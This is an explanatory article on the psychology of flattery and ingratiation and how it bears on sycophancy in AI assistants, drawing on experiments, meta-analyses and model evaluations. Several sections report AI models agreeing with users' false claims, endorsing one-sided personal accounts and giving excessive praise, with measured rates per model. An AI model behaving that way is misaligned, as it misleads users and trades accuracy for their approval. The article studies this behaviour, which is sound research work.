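# Flattery, ingratiation and how people judge AI assistants

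## What are flattery and ingratiation, and what counts as flattery by an AI assistant?

Flattery is praise or agreement that goes beyond what the speaker has grounds for. A shop assistant flatters by telling every customer that the coat suits them, and a junior manager does so by calling the director's weak plan inspired. Social psychologists use the term ingratiation for behaviour meant to make a particular person like you, usually for some gain. Flattery is one form of it and doing favours is another. Psychologists have run experiments on flattery and ingratiation since the 1960s.

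The same questions now come up about AI assistants, chat programs such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude. These programs often agree with, praise or validate their users more than the facts warrant, which researchers call sycophancy. How far the older research applies to them depends on how much sycophancy resembles human flattery.

### Jones's definition and his four tactics

The systematic study of ingratiation starts with the American social psychologist Edward E. Jones and his 1964 book *Ingratiation*. His definition, as quoted in *Please Like Me*, a study of office politics, is "strategic behaviors illicitly designed to influence a particular other" in how attractive that person finds one's qualities.

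*The Construction and Maintenance of Social Self-Presentation in Ingratiation Encounters* (Tulips, 1977), a doctoral thesis that reviews Jones's book, explains why Jones's definition includes the word "illicitly". Jones also offered a looser definition, any behaviour meant to make the actor more attractive to the other person, but conceded that it was far too broad, since nearly everyone tries to be liked nearly all the time. Ingratiation had to go beyond this normal amount. Jones borrowed from the sociologist Erving Goffman the idea that people in conversation keep an unspoken contract to protect each other's dignity. The ingratiator appears to honour the contract while seeking a benefit that lies outside the conversation.

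Jones described four main tactics. The most familiar is praising the other person, as when a student tells a professor that her lecture was the best of the term. Jones thought praise worked best when it was about qualities the person privately doubted having. A careful flatterer might first admit a weakness the target already knows about, so that the compliment sounds honest.

Conforming to the other person's opinions can be just as effective. A new employee who hears that the director dislikes remote work might claim to dislike it too. Jones suggested disagreeing on trivial matters and agreeing where the other person badly wants something to be true but isn't sure of it. Agreeing after first disagreeing is also more flattering than agreeing all along, because the change of mind implies respect.

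Presenting oneself well is a tactic, as when a job candidate who knows that the interviewer values punctuality mentions that he has never missed a deadline. Tulips gives the cruder example of a social climber who invents an aristocratic ancestor. But the textbook chapter *Self-Presentation* (2013) cites Jones's later view that people mostly manage impressions through "selective disclosures and omissions" rather than invention, and *When and How Ingratiation Boosts Coworker-Directed Cooperative Behavior* treats deceit as an optional part of ingratiation.

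Favours show most clearly why the definition needs a motive. In her encyclopedia entry *Ingratiation*, the psychologist Roos Vonk gives the example of helping a friend study for an exam. This is ingratiation if you do it because you want to borrow the friend's car afterwards, and plain helpfulness otherwise, but the two look identical from outside. Psychologists call the hoped-for gain an ulterior motive, and suspecting one is a reason to doubt the kindness. The person being flattered is called the target, and a third person watching is called the observer. According to Vonk, observers tend to notice ingratiation quickly and targets tend not to.

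Vonk adds that flatterers often fail to notice the flattery too. Jones called this the "autistic conspiracy", using "autistic" in its old sense of thinking that follows one's wishes. The flatterer wants something and the target enjoys the compliment, so neither has much reason to examine the exchange.

### The ingratiator's dilemma

An employee up for promotion has more reason than usual to praise the manager who will decide, and the manager has more reason to question her motives. Jones called this the ingratiator's dilemma. The more people depend on someone, the more they want to flatter that person and the more suspect their flattery looks.

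In Tulips's account of Jones's theory, people deciding whether to ingratiate weigh the value of the goal (including whether anybody else could supply it), the chance that the attempt will succeed, and whether they can see the behaviour as legitimate. A flatterer who gets caught can end up worse off than one who kept quiet. Depending on the other person makes the goal more valuable, but it also makes the motive visible, which lowers the chance of success. A compliment from a colleague who retires next week would raise no suspicion, but that colleague has little reason to give one.

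Later researchers often explain the dilemma in terms of rank. *Psyched-up to Suck-up* (2016), a study of how corporate directors win recommendations for board seats, describes high-status people as both the most attractive targets of influence and the hardest to ingratiate. Vonk's distinction between targets and observers complicates this. If the target is the last to become suspicious, the dilemma may hurt a flatterer's reputation more with coworkers than with the boss.

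### What the tactics look like in an assistant

An assistant that opens its answer by calling an ordinary question a great one is using explicit praise, just as Jones's student did with the professor. Agreeing with a user's false claim is a close counterpart of opinion conformity. For example, an assistant may correctly calculate 18 − 12 when nobody has suggested an answer, but agree that it is 5 when a user says so.

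A third kind, validation of the user's conduct, mixes the two. The user gives a one-sided account of something they have done or are about to do, and the assistant endorses both the decision and the person. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) gives examples such as agreeing that a partner is "definitely gaslighting" the user, based only on the user's account, or that quitting a job tomorrow with no plan sounds right. Cheng and colleagues have counted how often models affirm users in this way, as part of the experiments on single conversations. Validation is harder to detect than an arithmetic error because a personal dispute has no established correct answer to check the response against.

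Favours do not help to identify flattery here, since doing what the user asks is the service itself.

*Alignment Without Understanding* (Du, Xie and colleagues, 2025) divides sycophancy by what the assistant goes along with. Informational sycophancy concerns factual claims, cognitive sycophancy concerns the user's judgments and evaluations, and affective sycophancy concerns feelings. In this scheme, the false sum is informational and the verdict on the partner is mostly cognitive.

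An assistant can flatter without wanting anything. Developers train models towards the answers that people rate highly, so if raters even slightly prefer replies with compliments, compliments become more frequent without any plan to win over a particular user. Du and colleagues describe AI sycophancy as a by-product of training data, training objectives and design choices, and human sycophancy as deliberate manoeuvring for advantage. Jones's definition fits an assistant only in part. The behaviour matches his tactics and may have the effect he described, but "strategic" and "illicitly" imply a purpose. That purpose could be the company's, since it earns money when users come back. This is a fair reason for users to be wary, but it doesn't show that anyone at the company chose the compliments. Vonk's unaware flatterers are a slightly closer match, though even they have something to gain. For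 assistants, it makes more sense to define flattery by the mismatch between the praise and its grounds, and to treat the speaker's motive as a separate question.

Du and colleagues also point out that human sycophancy usually happens inside a hierarchy and often in front of other people, whereas an assistant holds no rank and talks to one user in private. The user therefore lacks two things that normally help expose a flatterer. The assistant has no obvious motive, such as promotion, to raise the suspicion behind the ingratiator's dilemma, and no observer is present to recognize the flattery.

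### Praise and agreement inside the model

*Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2025) tested whether an assistant's different kinds of flattery all come from a single eagerness to please, by looking at the internal workings of several openly available language models.

The researchers used simple arithmetic and factual questions in which the user made a right or wrong claim, with replies that did or did not contain praise. They kept only questions that the model answered correctly when the wording was neutral, so that they would not mistake ignorance for sycophancy. A language model processes text through a stack of layers, each of which represents the text as a long list of numbers. For each behaviour, the researchers averaged these numbers over examples that showed it and subtracted the average over examples that did not. The difference is a direction in the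 model's internal space that represents the behaviour.

In the early layers, the directions for agreeing with a true claim and agreeing with a false one were almost identical (a cosine similarity of about 0.99, where 1 means identical directions and 0 means unrelated ones). Their similarity fell to about 0.07 by layer 25, then partly recovered in later layers. The similarity between praise and either kind of agreement stayed below 0.2 throughout. The researchers then added each direction to the model's activations while it generated text. Adding the false-agreement direction increased false agreement and left praise roughly unchanged, while adding the praise direction increased praise and left false agreement roughly unchanged.

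This is decent evidence that endorsing wrong answers and praising users are separate behaviours, at least in the models tested, which were mostly small. The main limitation is that the researchers inserted the praise themselves and did not distinguish deserved praise from excessive praise, so the result concerns praise in general. They repeated the analysis on harder material, including untemplated conversations of several turns, and the separation held. A model trained to stop endorsing wrong answers may therefore correct its users but still flatter them.

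### Measuring excessive praise

Whether praise is excessive depends on who receives it and for what. Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2026) built a measure on this idea in *Sycophantic Praise*. In one of their examples, it is fine to tell a five-year-old who solves an easy sum that they did a great job, but saying "Great work!" to an engineer who solves a similar sum is flattery.

The measure works in steps. A language model goes through each reply sentence by sentence, marks any praise, and labels it as praise of the person ("You're brilliant"), of the process ("You thought through this carefully") or of the outcome ("That's a strong argument"). Educational psychologists care about the difference because they associate praise of the person with a sense of worth that hangs on success, and praise of the process with persistence. Each instance gets a strength between 0 and 1, and the strengths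 add up to the observed praise P. The researchers then estimate how much praise the situation warrants:

W = α · σ(β₀ + β₁ · (V − E))

V is the quality of the user's contribution and E is the quality one would expect from that user, both between 0 and 1. The function σ is an S-shaped curve, so warranted praise rises as people beat expectations and then levels off. The constants α and the two βs are fitted to human judgments. Excess praise is P minus W, or zero if W is larger. The researchers calculate excess praise separately for person, process and outcome, then combine the three with weights.

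On held-out examples, the score ranked an excessive reply above an acceptable one about 92% of the time, against 70% when the researchers asked GPT-5.4 to judge. Some of that advantage probably arises because the same two authors labelled both the examples used to fit the score's constants and the test examples. Two veteran schoolteachers who had never seen the framework agreed with the authors only moderately (a Cohen's kappa of 0.454, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). People recognise excessive praise, but they disagree about how much is excessive, so the rates below would change with the threshold.

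| Model | Replies with excessive praise, all tasks | Moral-reasoning tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 12.0% | 41.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 15.1% | 53.9% |
| Qwen3 30B | 29.0% | not given here |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 32.3% | 67.7% |

Rates of excessive praise vary much more between subjects than between models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave excessive praise in 0.3% of replies to chemistry questions and 1.3% of replies to economics questions. Given the meaningless sentence "The universe is the ground of a jumble of balance", it said the sentence had a "poetic, contemplative quality".

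### How common it is in real conversations

Those rates come from prompts that researchers wrote, whereas Anthropic's April 2026 analysis used real conversations. The company sampled a million conversations from claude.ai in March and April, kept one per user, and identified roughly 38,000 in which people wanted advice on what to do in their own lives. A Claude model then graded whether Claude had been willing to push back, held its position when challenged, kept praise in proportion to merit, and spoken frankly.

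It found sycophancy in 9% of these conversations, rising to 25% when the subject was relationships and 38% when it was spirituality. The rate was 18% where the user had pushed back against Claude and 9% where the user had not. Anthropic used such patterns to build training examples. It then tested models by starting them from conversations that had already gone wrong, and reported that Claude Opus 4.7 showed half the sycophancy of Opus 4.6 on relationship guidance. The company says it cannot attribute the improvement to the new training data in particular, since much else changes between models.

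The 9% figure deserves some caution because the company graded its own product with its own product. It also combines praise, agreement and backing down, which research on model internals suggests are partly different things, and it isn't comparable with the 12% for Sonnet 4.6. Still, both studies find the behaviour concentrated on questions whose answers nobody can look up. Jones would have expected this of a human flatterer, since agreement pleases people most when they hope something is true but can't be sure.

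### Ratings, liking and credibility

Companies use several methods, including short ratings and A/B tests, to learn how users respond to AI assistants. A short rating is a user's immediate judgment of a single response or conversation. Users give such ratings through the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under each reply on claude.ai, or by choosing the better of two answers shown on a screen. In an A/B test, a company gives two versions of a product to randomly chosen groups of users and compares what they do, such as how many return the next day. An A/B test measures behaviour rather than opinion, and how much it reveals about lasting effects depends on how long the company runs it.

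A longer-run judgment is what a user thinks of an assistant, or does about it, after weeks of use or after finding out how its advice turned out. It can differ from the user's short-run rating of the same conversation. The Decoder's *"Daddy", "Master", "Guru"* reports that Anthropic analyzed 1.5 million Claude conversations and found that a small fraction undermined users' ability to make their own decisions. The affected users at first rated those conversations positively.

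People also use the word "trust" for two different attitudes, liking and credibility. Liking is warmth towards a source, and credibility is the belief that what it says is accurate. Someone can be fond of an uncle but never take his advice on money. The psychologist Godfrey found a similar difference in an experiment with 50 pairs of Princeton students. The students talked for twenty minutes, and a week later one member of some pairs had instructions to make the other like them. Their partners' ratings of how likeable they were rose from 6.55 to 7.35 on a ten-point scale, while ratings of their competence barely changed, from 5.85 to 5.80. A thumbs-up doesn't show which of the two attitudes a user has, so researchers have to ask about credibility separately.

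## Why do people like those who flatter them?

Godfrey's students made their partners like them more in a single conversation. Psychologists have four main explanations: people want to think well of themselves, they tend to like anyone who seems to like them, they are drawn to people who share their opinions, and a compliment puts them in a good mood. One compliment could work in all four ways at once, so it is hard to say which matters most. But the explanations have different implications for who should be susceptible. If flattery works only by feeding the target's self-image, for example, a person who overhears it should not like the flatterer any more for it.

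### Self-image, returned liking, agreement and mood

Psychologists call the wish to think well of oneself self-enhancement. Some of the best evidence that flattery exploits this wish comes from an experiment with 55 students, described in the trade magazine Medical Economics. The students read a gushing mailing from a shop. They knew the shop wanted their custom, but they rated it more highly after reading the mailing, both when they had to answer quickly and when asked again a few days later. The effect was larger in students who had criticised themselves and smaller in students who had practised self-affirmation, which usually means writing about a value or strength that matters to you. This makes sense if praise satisfies a need, since people who have just met that need another way should want less praise. The idea that people like flatterers because they feel liked in return is a poor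 explanation here, since nobody reading a mass mailing could think the shop was fond of them personally.

People may also like flatterers because they return the liking that a compliment expresses. Cavazza and Guidetti, in *Captatio Benevolentiae*, had 63 students at the University of Modena and Reggio Emilia read about 250 words of a speech by an invented candidate for student representative. For some students, the speech included an extra sentence saying he had always valued the students of their department. These students rated him higher than those who read the speech without the compliment, on a scale that combined qualities such as skill and sincerity with willingness to vote for him. They didn't seem to have thought harder about the speech, judging by the thoughts they wrote down afterwards, and they were no less suspicious of his motives. Cavazza and Guidetti conclude that the students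 returned the candidate's liking more or less automatically. The evidence is indirect, because they reached this conclusion by ruling out other explanations and didn't ask whether the students felt liked.

People may also feel they owe something in return for a compliment. *Too Naïve to Lead* (Rogers, Sezer and Klein, 2023), a study of flattery in organisations, describes people who repay praise with favourable treatment. A manager who grants a flatterer's request gets gratitude immediately, while resentment from other staff comes later, if at all. So flattery can win favours even from someone who doesn't particularly like the flatterer.

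Agreement needs a different explanation, since someone who shares your view of remote work hasn't said anything about you. In a 1961 experiment, the psychologist Donn Byrne gave students a questionnaire about their attitudes. He later showed them one that another student had supposedly filled in, with answers he had made up to match or contradict their own. Participants liked the stranger much more when the answers matched. They couldn't have been returning the stranger's liking, because the stranger didn't know who they were. The usual explanation is that people want to be right and take agreement as a sign that they are. JoVE, a publisher of science teaching videos, explains opinion conformity as an appeal to people's preference for the like-minded.

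Flattery may also work through mood. A compliment feels good, and people may credit that feeling to whoever is there. The psychologist William Griffitt found in 1970 that students liked a stranger less when they made the judgment in an uncomfortably hot room, although the stranger had nothing to do with the heat. The pleasure of a compliment could likewise make people like someone more. But if mood were the whole explanation, anything else that made people feel equally good would work as well as flattery. Mood also doesn't easily explain the shop experiment, where the higher ratings were still there a few days later, when any lift in mood had presumably worn off.

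### How much flattery helps

Gordon (1996), in *Impact of Ingratiation on Judgments and Evaluations*, pooled the existing studies in a meta-analysis and found that ingratiation had a small positive effect on how people evaluated the ingratiator's performance and a significantly larger one on how much they liked the ingratiator. Similarly, Godfrey's students came to be seen as more likeable but not more competent.

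*Political Skills which Increase Income*, a post on the forum LessWrong, tabulates Gordon's figures from 69 studies. It gives the effects as Cohen's d, the difference in average rating between people who used a tactic and people who did not, in standard deviations.

| Tactic | Effect (d) |
|---|---|
| Praising the other person | 0.31 |
| Agreeing with their opinions | 0.23 |
| Presenting oneself well | 0.15 |
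| Several tactics together, or a free choice of tactic | 0.10 |
| Doing favours | 0.05 |

These effects are modest. If ratings follow a bell curve, a d of 0.31 means that about 62% of flatterers are rated above the average person who doesn't flatter, compared with 50% if flattery had no effect. For favours, the figure is 52%. But the two tactics with the largest effects, praise and agreement, are the ones AI assistants use most.

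The effects of different kinds of self-presentation vary widely around their average. Modesty had an effect of 0.77 and apologising for a poor performance 0.59, both well above flattery, whereas self-promotion had a negative effect of 0.17. Each figure rests on fewer studies than the overall average, so the exact sizes are less certain. But they suggest that people are more easily won over when a speaker talks about them than when he talks about his own merits.

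How well a tactic works also depends on rank. Flattery was the most effective tactic whoever the target was, and by a wide margin when the target was a superior. Between equals, agreement worked almost as well. This is consistent with Jones's dilemma, in which depending on someone makes praise of them look suspect. Flattery can be the best tactic to use on a boss and still work less well on the boss than on someone with nothing to give.

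Obvious flattery worked less well than subtle flattery, but it still had some effect. People who realise that someone is flattering them for gain generally still appreciate it a little. James Westphal and Guy Shani, who studied company directors seeking board seats, suspected that successful ingratiators first get themselves to like the target, according to The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society. People who really like the target don't have to pretend, so their flattery is less obvious.

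*Political Skills which Increase Income* reports that ingratiation had much larger effects in the laboratory than in the field, where the average effect was negative. One reader of the post suggested that flattery might work only at first, on strangers in a short experiment, and backfire among people who work together for years. Another commenter noted that the setting no longer made a significant difference once Gordon controlled for how obvious the ingratiation was. Flattery may therefore do badly in offices because it is easier to spot there, since colleagues know how you normally talk and notice when you change. This makes the lab-field gap weak evidence that flattery becomes less effective over time.

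A 2003 meta-analysis by Chad Higgins, Timothy Judge and Gerald Ferris covered 23 studies of influence tactics at work. It found a correlation of 0.23 between ingratiation and career success, close to the 0.26 for making a reasoned argument. The correlation for ingratiation was 0.33 in laboratory studies and 0.21 in field studies. Some of the field correlation could be due to reverse causation, because employees who already get on well with their manager may find it easier to pay compliments.

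### The target and the observer

Gordon also found that the effects depended on whether the person judging the ingratiator was the target or an onlooker. The psychologist Roos Vonk studied this difference in her 2002 paper *Self-Serving Interpretations of Flattery*. In this kind of comparison, some participants meet a person who flatters them, while others watch the same episode with the compliments going to somebody else. As she explains in *Ingratiation*, researchers can also add a control group that meets a person who does not ingratiate, which shows whether the flattery had any effect.

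This design is strong because targets and observers have the same evidence about the speaker. They hear the same words in the same tone and can see equally well what the speaker stands to gain. If people judged flatterers only on that evidence, the two groups would agree.

People who are flattered like the flatterer more than observers do. Rogers and colleagues, summarising Vonk's results, add that targets also find flatterers more credible, while observers are readier to attribute cynical motives to them. In Godfrey's experiment, by contrast, the students gained only in likeability.

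Vonk's explanation is that targets interpret flattery in a self-serving way. A target who decides that the speaker is insincere also has to give up the compliment. Suppose a client tells an architect that her last building was a masterpiece. If she concludes that he just wants a discount, she can no longer take the praise at face value. Her business partner, who is also listening, loses no compliment by reaching the same conclusion. Targets therefore have a reason, which observers lack, not to look closely at the speaker's motives.

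Observers recognize flattery because they can see that the flatterer depends on the target. The target can see this dependence just as easily but, on this account, has little wish to notice it.

The gap has other possible explanations. The target has to take part in the conversation, which leaves less attention for wondering about the speaker's motives. The target also feels some obligation to be gracious.

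A more serious rival explanation is that most people already think fairly well of themselves, so praise sounds accurate to them. If the architect believes her building was good, she has no reason to question the client's praise, even if she has no vanity. Her partner may simply think less of the building. On this view, the architect is comparing the praise with what she already believes, as she would any other statement, rather than protecting a compliment. Evidence from people who think badly of themselves could separate the two explanations, because they would like to hear praise but have no reason to find it accurate.

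### Observers have their own biases

A 2013 study by the consumer researchers Elaine Chan and Jaideep Sengupta suggests that people who see someone else being flattered are not neutral judges. Their opinion of the flatterer may not show what the target would think if vanity played no part. A summary from the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology describes four experiments in which people in a shop see a salesperson compliment another customer's dress sense. The researchers were particularly interested in compliments that come after the purchase, when there is less reason for suspicion because the salesperson has already made the sale.

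The researchers measured two kinds of attitude towards the salesperson. An explicit attitude is a person's evaluation after thinking, while an implicit attitude is an immediate gut reaction, which they captured by giving participants very little time to answer. Observers reacted negatively even to flattery that seemed sincere, but only in their implicit attitudes. Their explicit attitudes were more charitable.

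Chan and Sengupta attribute the reaction to envy. People generally envy those who are similar to them, and in the first experiment observers disliked the salesperson more when the other customer resembled them. In later experiments, flattery that seemed sincere produced benign envy, which makes people want to improve themselves, while flattery that seemed insincere produced malicious envy, which makes them want to hurt the envied person. Both kinds frustrated observers, and the frustration made them dislike both the salesperson and the other customer.

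In the last experiment, participants who had watched the flattery were more willing to buy an expensive, stylish pair of jeans instead of a cheaper, plainer pair. The effect was stronger after a delay, when the purchase no longer felt connected to the irritating salesperson. So the shop could gain from flattery that its other customers resented. The result also suggests that what people buy is an unreliable guide to their attitudes.

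The researchers concluded that observers are "negative-biased". If so, some of the gap Vonk described comes from observers rating the flatterer harshly, and the size of the gap is a poor measure of how far flattery has misled the target. A control group that receives no flattery is a better baseline than observers.

Employees who see a colleague ingratiating himself may shun him as well as feel irritated. *'I disdain the company of flatterers!'*, an article in *Human Relations*, explains this shunning by social comparison. Kim (2019), in a doctoral thesis at Arizona State University, calls ingratiation a double-edged sword because it builds a good relationship with the supervisor, but others who see it often dislike both the behaviour and the person.

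Leaders who reward flattery may also damage their own reputations. Rogers and colleagues ran seven main studies and six supplementary ones, with 4,612 participants, on how people judge leaders who grant favours to flatterers. Observers tended to see these leaders as naive, or too unworldly to notice what the flatterer wanted. They also thought the leaders less competent, felt less committed to them, and thought the organisation less fair.

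Observers recognize the flattery and assume that any sensible person would too, so they conclude that a leader who rewards it missed something obvious. But the leader may have noticed the flattery and granted the favour for other reasons. Observers also underestimate how different the compliment feels to the person receiving it.

Warmth was the exception, because granting a favour is a friendly act and could make leaders whom the observers didn't yet know seem warmer. Established leaders didn't seem warmer for it, since people who know a leader are more likely to think about who lost out.

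Praise can also raise a speaker's ratings among people who only observe it. When the Italian students read a speech that praised philosophy students instead of their own department, their rating of the candidate fell between those of the other two groups and did not differ significantly from either. With 63 people divided into three groups, the experiment could easily have missed a real difference. So Cavazza and Guidetti ran a larger one online, in which a candidate for political office addressed either students or farmers, with or without a compliment. They excluded 41 of the 175 participants for not remembering which group he had addressed. Across the two experiments, they found that praise raised the candidate's ratings among both the people he praised and observers, and that suspicion of his motives did not account for the results.

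They suggest that observers transfer the attitude back to the speaker, so that a candidate who speaks kindly of others seems kind. This conflicts with the envy result less than it seems to, because envy is strongest towards people like oneself, and the second experiment deliberately used groups with little in common. The students also gave considered ratings, whereas Chan and Sengupta found the hostility only in quick reactions. People also expect a politician to compliment a room full of farmers out of politeness, whereas an employee who compliments the boss may be competing with the people watching.

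### Do people who doubt themselves like flattery?

If everyone wants praise equally, people with low self-esteem want it as much as anyone else. A compensatory version of this idea predicts that they want it most, because they get so little. The psychologist William Swann's self-verification theory predicts the opposite, because it holds that people want others to see them as they see themselves, even when that view is unflattering. A stable view of yourself lets you predict how others will treat you and makes the world seem coherent. If you are sure that you're dull company, you will think a stranger who calls you fascinating has misread you, and you may reasonably expect the friendship to go badly once he finds out.

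The shop experiment seems to favour the compensatory version, since students who had criticised themselves responded more strongly to the flattering letter. But it doesn't really test Swann's theory, which is about settled beliefs. A few minutes of self-criticism lowers a person's mood or confidence for a while, but doesn't give them a settled belief that they are inadequate.

*When flattery gets you nowhere* (Gagne, Khan and colleagues, 2008) examined self-esteem and flattery among people who may have good reason to resist it. People in a relationship can protect it by attributing an attractive outsider's compliments to the situation, for example by assuming that anyone at a party would have said the same thing. People with high self-esteem were less inclined to do this. They instead protected the relationship by rating the outsider as less attractive than single people did.

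The result fits Swann's theory in that people with higher self-esteem were more willing to accept the praise. It also supports Vonk's view, because *When flattery gets you nowhere* shows people interpreting a compliment in the way that suits them, in this case by disbelieving it. The relationship complicates both readings, since someone who discounts a compliment to protect a partnership may readily accept the same words from a boss.

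Swann himself thought that both theories could be right about different reactions. In *The Cognitive-Affective Crossfire* (1987), Swann, Griffin and colleagues gave favourable or unfavourable feedback to people with positive or negative views of themselves, then measured their beliefs about the feedback separately from their feelings. Beliefs followed self-consistency, as people thought feedback described them better when it matched their view of themselves. Feelings followed self-enhancement, as people found favourable feedback more pleasant whatever they thought of themselves. Someone with low self-esteem can therefore enjoy a compliment without believing it, which is the "crossfire" of the title.

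Rejecting praise also seems to take more thought than enjoying it, because you have to compare the praise with what you think of yourself rather than just notice that it is positive. In later experiments by Swann and others, people with negative self-views chose whether to meet someone who had judged them favourably or someone who had judged them unfavourably. When they had to decide in a hurry, they tended to choose the person who had praised them, as other people did, but when they had time to think, they tended to choose the critic.

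This helps to reconcile self-verification with Jones's advice to praise people for qualities they hope to have but aren't sure of. Someone who is unsure whether she speaks well in public has no firm view for the praise to contradict, so she can both enjoy it and believe it. Someone who is certain that she speaks badly can enjoy the praise but not believe it. Low self-esteem alone doesn't distinguish them, because it covers both people who doubt themselves and people who are sure of their faults.

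Researchers disagree about why people who are flattered think better of the flatterer than observers do. Vonk argues that they want the praise to be true. This is a good explanation of why almost everyone enjoys flattery, but a weaker one of why they believe it. They probably believe it partly because most people think well of themselves, so a compliment agrees with what they already thought.

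## Does flattery still work when its target suspects it is insincere?

The people in Swann's experiments could enjoy praise that they didn't believe because it didn't match what they thought of themselves. People also disbelieve praise because of who gives it. A man who thinks he looks good in a jacket may still discount a compliment from a clerk who earns commission.

The consumer researchers Elaine Chan and Jaideep Sengupta accepted that people who notice an ulterior motive think less of the flatterer. But they predicted that people's initial pleasure at the flattery would persist alongside this lower opinion (quoted in Alex's 2010 blog post *Does Insincere Flattery Work?*). They tested the prediction in their 2010 paper *Insincere Flattery Actually Works*.

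### The department store leaflet

The gushing shop mailing in the last section came from this research. Students read a leaflet for a new department store that the researchers had made up. It described the store and lavishly praised the reader's sense of style and eye for high fashion. The students had good reason to dismiss the praise, since whoever wrote it had never seen them and the store wanted to sell them clothes. According to Scientific American's *Flattery Will Get You Far*, participants overwhelmingly recognised the leaflet as flattery with a sales motive. If they hadn't, the experiment would only have shown that flattery can fool people.

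The students then rated the leaflet and the store. Some had five seconds to answer each question, while others had no time limit. As in their later work on observers, the researchers used the hurried answers to measure implicit attitudes and the unhurried ones to measure explicit attitudes. According to a summary from the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (HKUST), where Chan and Sengupta did the work, the hurried students rated both the leaflet and the store's sincerity far higher. The quick ratings also better predicted how likely students thought they were to buy from the store or join its club.

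Behaviour is better evidence than ratings, so in another experiment the researchers offered students a choice of two coupons, one for the store with the flattering leaflet and one for a store whose leaflet contained no flattery. Among students who chose immediately, 54% took the flattering store's coupon, compared with 80% of those who came back three days later to choose.

The 54% is about what you would expect if people had no preference between the stores, so flattery seems to have helped the store very little at first. It helped a lot after three days. HKUST's summary doesn't give the size of the groups, but in groups of 30 the difference would amount to about eight students, so the direction of the change is more reliable than the exact percentages.

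The students were unimpressed at first and more favourable later, which is the reverse of the common claim that people enjoy flattery at first and then turn against it. But they read the leaflet only once, and the claim is usually about repeated flattery, which may affect people differently.

Some accounts overstate the research. HKUST's magazine feature *The Business of Emotion* describes the flattered students as more likely "to actually purchase from the store" after three days. The store did not exist, so the students could not have bought anything. They only chose a coupon, and people who prefer a free coupon for one store might still not spend money there.

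In a third study, students who had read the flattering leaflet also read bad news about the store, such as its limited range of clothes and high prices. Their considered ratings fell, but their quick ratings did not. Chan and Sengupta therefore argue that the good first reaction to flattery outlasts both the reader's own doubts and later criticism of the store.

### One attitude or two?

Chan and Sengupta explain these results with the theory of dual attitudes, which the psychologists Timothy Wilson, Samuel Lindsey and Tonya Schooler proposed in 2000. According to this theory, when people change their minds, the new opinion can override the old one without erasing it. Someone who learns that a favourite singer bullies his staff may say she no longer likes him but still feel pleasure when one of his songs comes on the radio.

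On this theory, recalling a considered opinion takes some effort, while the older reaction comes unprompted. A student who has just dismissed the leaflet still has her reasons in mind, but three days later she may remember only that there was something nice about that store. Chan and Sengupta write in their abstract, which the American Marketing Association reprints in *Even Phony Flattery Helps Close Deals*, that the implicit attitude has "more influential consequences" than the explicit one.

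The results could also reflect a single attitude. Some psychologists think that quick and slow measures capture the same attitude before and after a person has edited it. In that case, the hurried students had no time to correct their first impression or to take in the bad news about the store's prices. The coupon result could come from ordinary forgetting. In 1951, the psychologists Carl Hovland and Walter Weiss found that readers were less persuaded by an article when they thought its source was untrustworthy, but that this difference had disappeared about four weeks later. The students may likewise have remembered the store longer than their reasons for doubting it. The flattering leaflet may also have been more memorable than the other one.

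Which explanation is right matters little to a shop, because under all of them the customer's doubts fade and the shop keeps some benefit. It matters more to a customer who wants to resist the flattery. If people forget their doubts, reminding them of the shop's motive just before they choose should be enough to bring the doubts back. If people hold two attitudes, the reminder would bring back their considered opinion, but the favourable reaction would remain and could influence any choice made without thinking.

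Students who practised self-affirmation before reading the leaflet gave the store lower quick ratings. The exercise made the praise less welcome rather than making students more suspicious. The other students still reacted favourably despite their suspicion.

The self-affirmation result also helps answer an objection to the main experiment, that people in a hurry may rate any store more kindly. Hurrying alone wouldn't explain why one group of hurried students gave lower ratings than another. Self-affirmation is less useful as practical advice, because the students did the exercise before the flattery and shoppers rarely know when a compliment is coming.

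### How far the leaflet results go

The participants were students, only 55 of them in one experiment, and students may respond differently to a fashion leaflet than older shoppers do. They had no history with the store and lost nothing by judging it favorably. The researchers followed them for at most three days. A customer who had bought a poor coat because of the flattery might well have felt differently by then.

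Psychologists have also become more doubtful about measures of implicit attitudes. The best known is the Implicit Association Test, in which people sort words or pictures as fast as they can. If someone is faster when flowers share a response key with pleasant words than when insects do, this counts as an automatic preference for flowers. In *Attitudes and the Implicit Association Test* (2001), Karpinski and Hilton found no correlation between people's scores on the test and the attitudes they reported, and only the reported attitudes predicted what they did. A pooled analysis a few years later found that the test predicted behaviour nearly as well as explicit measures did. But in 2019 Patrick Forscher and colleagues pooled 492 studies that had tried to change implicit measures, and found little sign that changing them changed behaviour.

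These criticisms don't apply directly to Chan and Sengupta, who asked people for their opinions and only limited the time they had to answer. But the 2019 analysis makes claims that a quick reaction drives later behaviour less secure. The coupon result is safer because it doesn't depend on an implicit measure. People chose the flattering store more often after three days, whatever the cause.

### Persuasion knowledge

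Based on this research, the American Marketing Association advises managers to use flattery even with customers they hardly know. Other research on salespeople suggests that this could backfire. Much of it concerns persuasion knowledge, a term the marketing researchers Marian Friestad and Peter Wright introduced in 1994 for what people know about attempts to persuade them. For example, most people know that a "today only" offer will probably be back next week.

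Campbell and Kirmani (2000), in *Consumers' Use of Persuasion Knowledge*, argued that people are more likely to use what they know about persuasion when the salesperson's motive comes to mind easily, which they call accessibility, and when they have attention to spare. A customer is busy with the conversation, while an onlooker is free to think about the salesperson's motive.

Their experiments supported this. According to Chen Xing's *Notes on Campbell & Kirmani (2000)*, a summary on a personal website, they varied how obvious the motive was by having the salesperson flatter the customer either before or after the purchase. When the motive was obvious, both customers and observers used their persuasion knowledge and doubted the salesperson's sincerity. When it was less obvious, the busy customers thought the salesperson more sincere than the observers did.

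Campbell and Kirmani's explanation is that people judge others in two steps. They first form an impression from what the person does, more or less automatically, so someone who gives a compliment seems nice. They then correct that impression for the circumstances, such as a salesperson's commission. This correction takes effort, and busy people often skip it. Distraction may therefore explain part of the gap between targets' and observers' judgments that Vonk attributes to vanity. According to Xing's notes, busy customers became more suspicious after a reminder of persuasion motives, even one unrelated to the sale, but not after a reminder of sales tactics in general.

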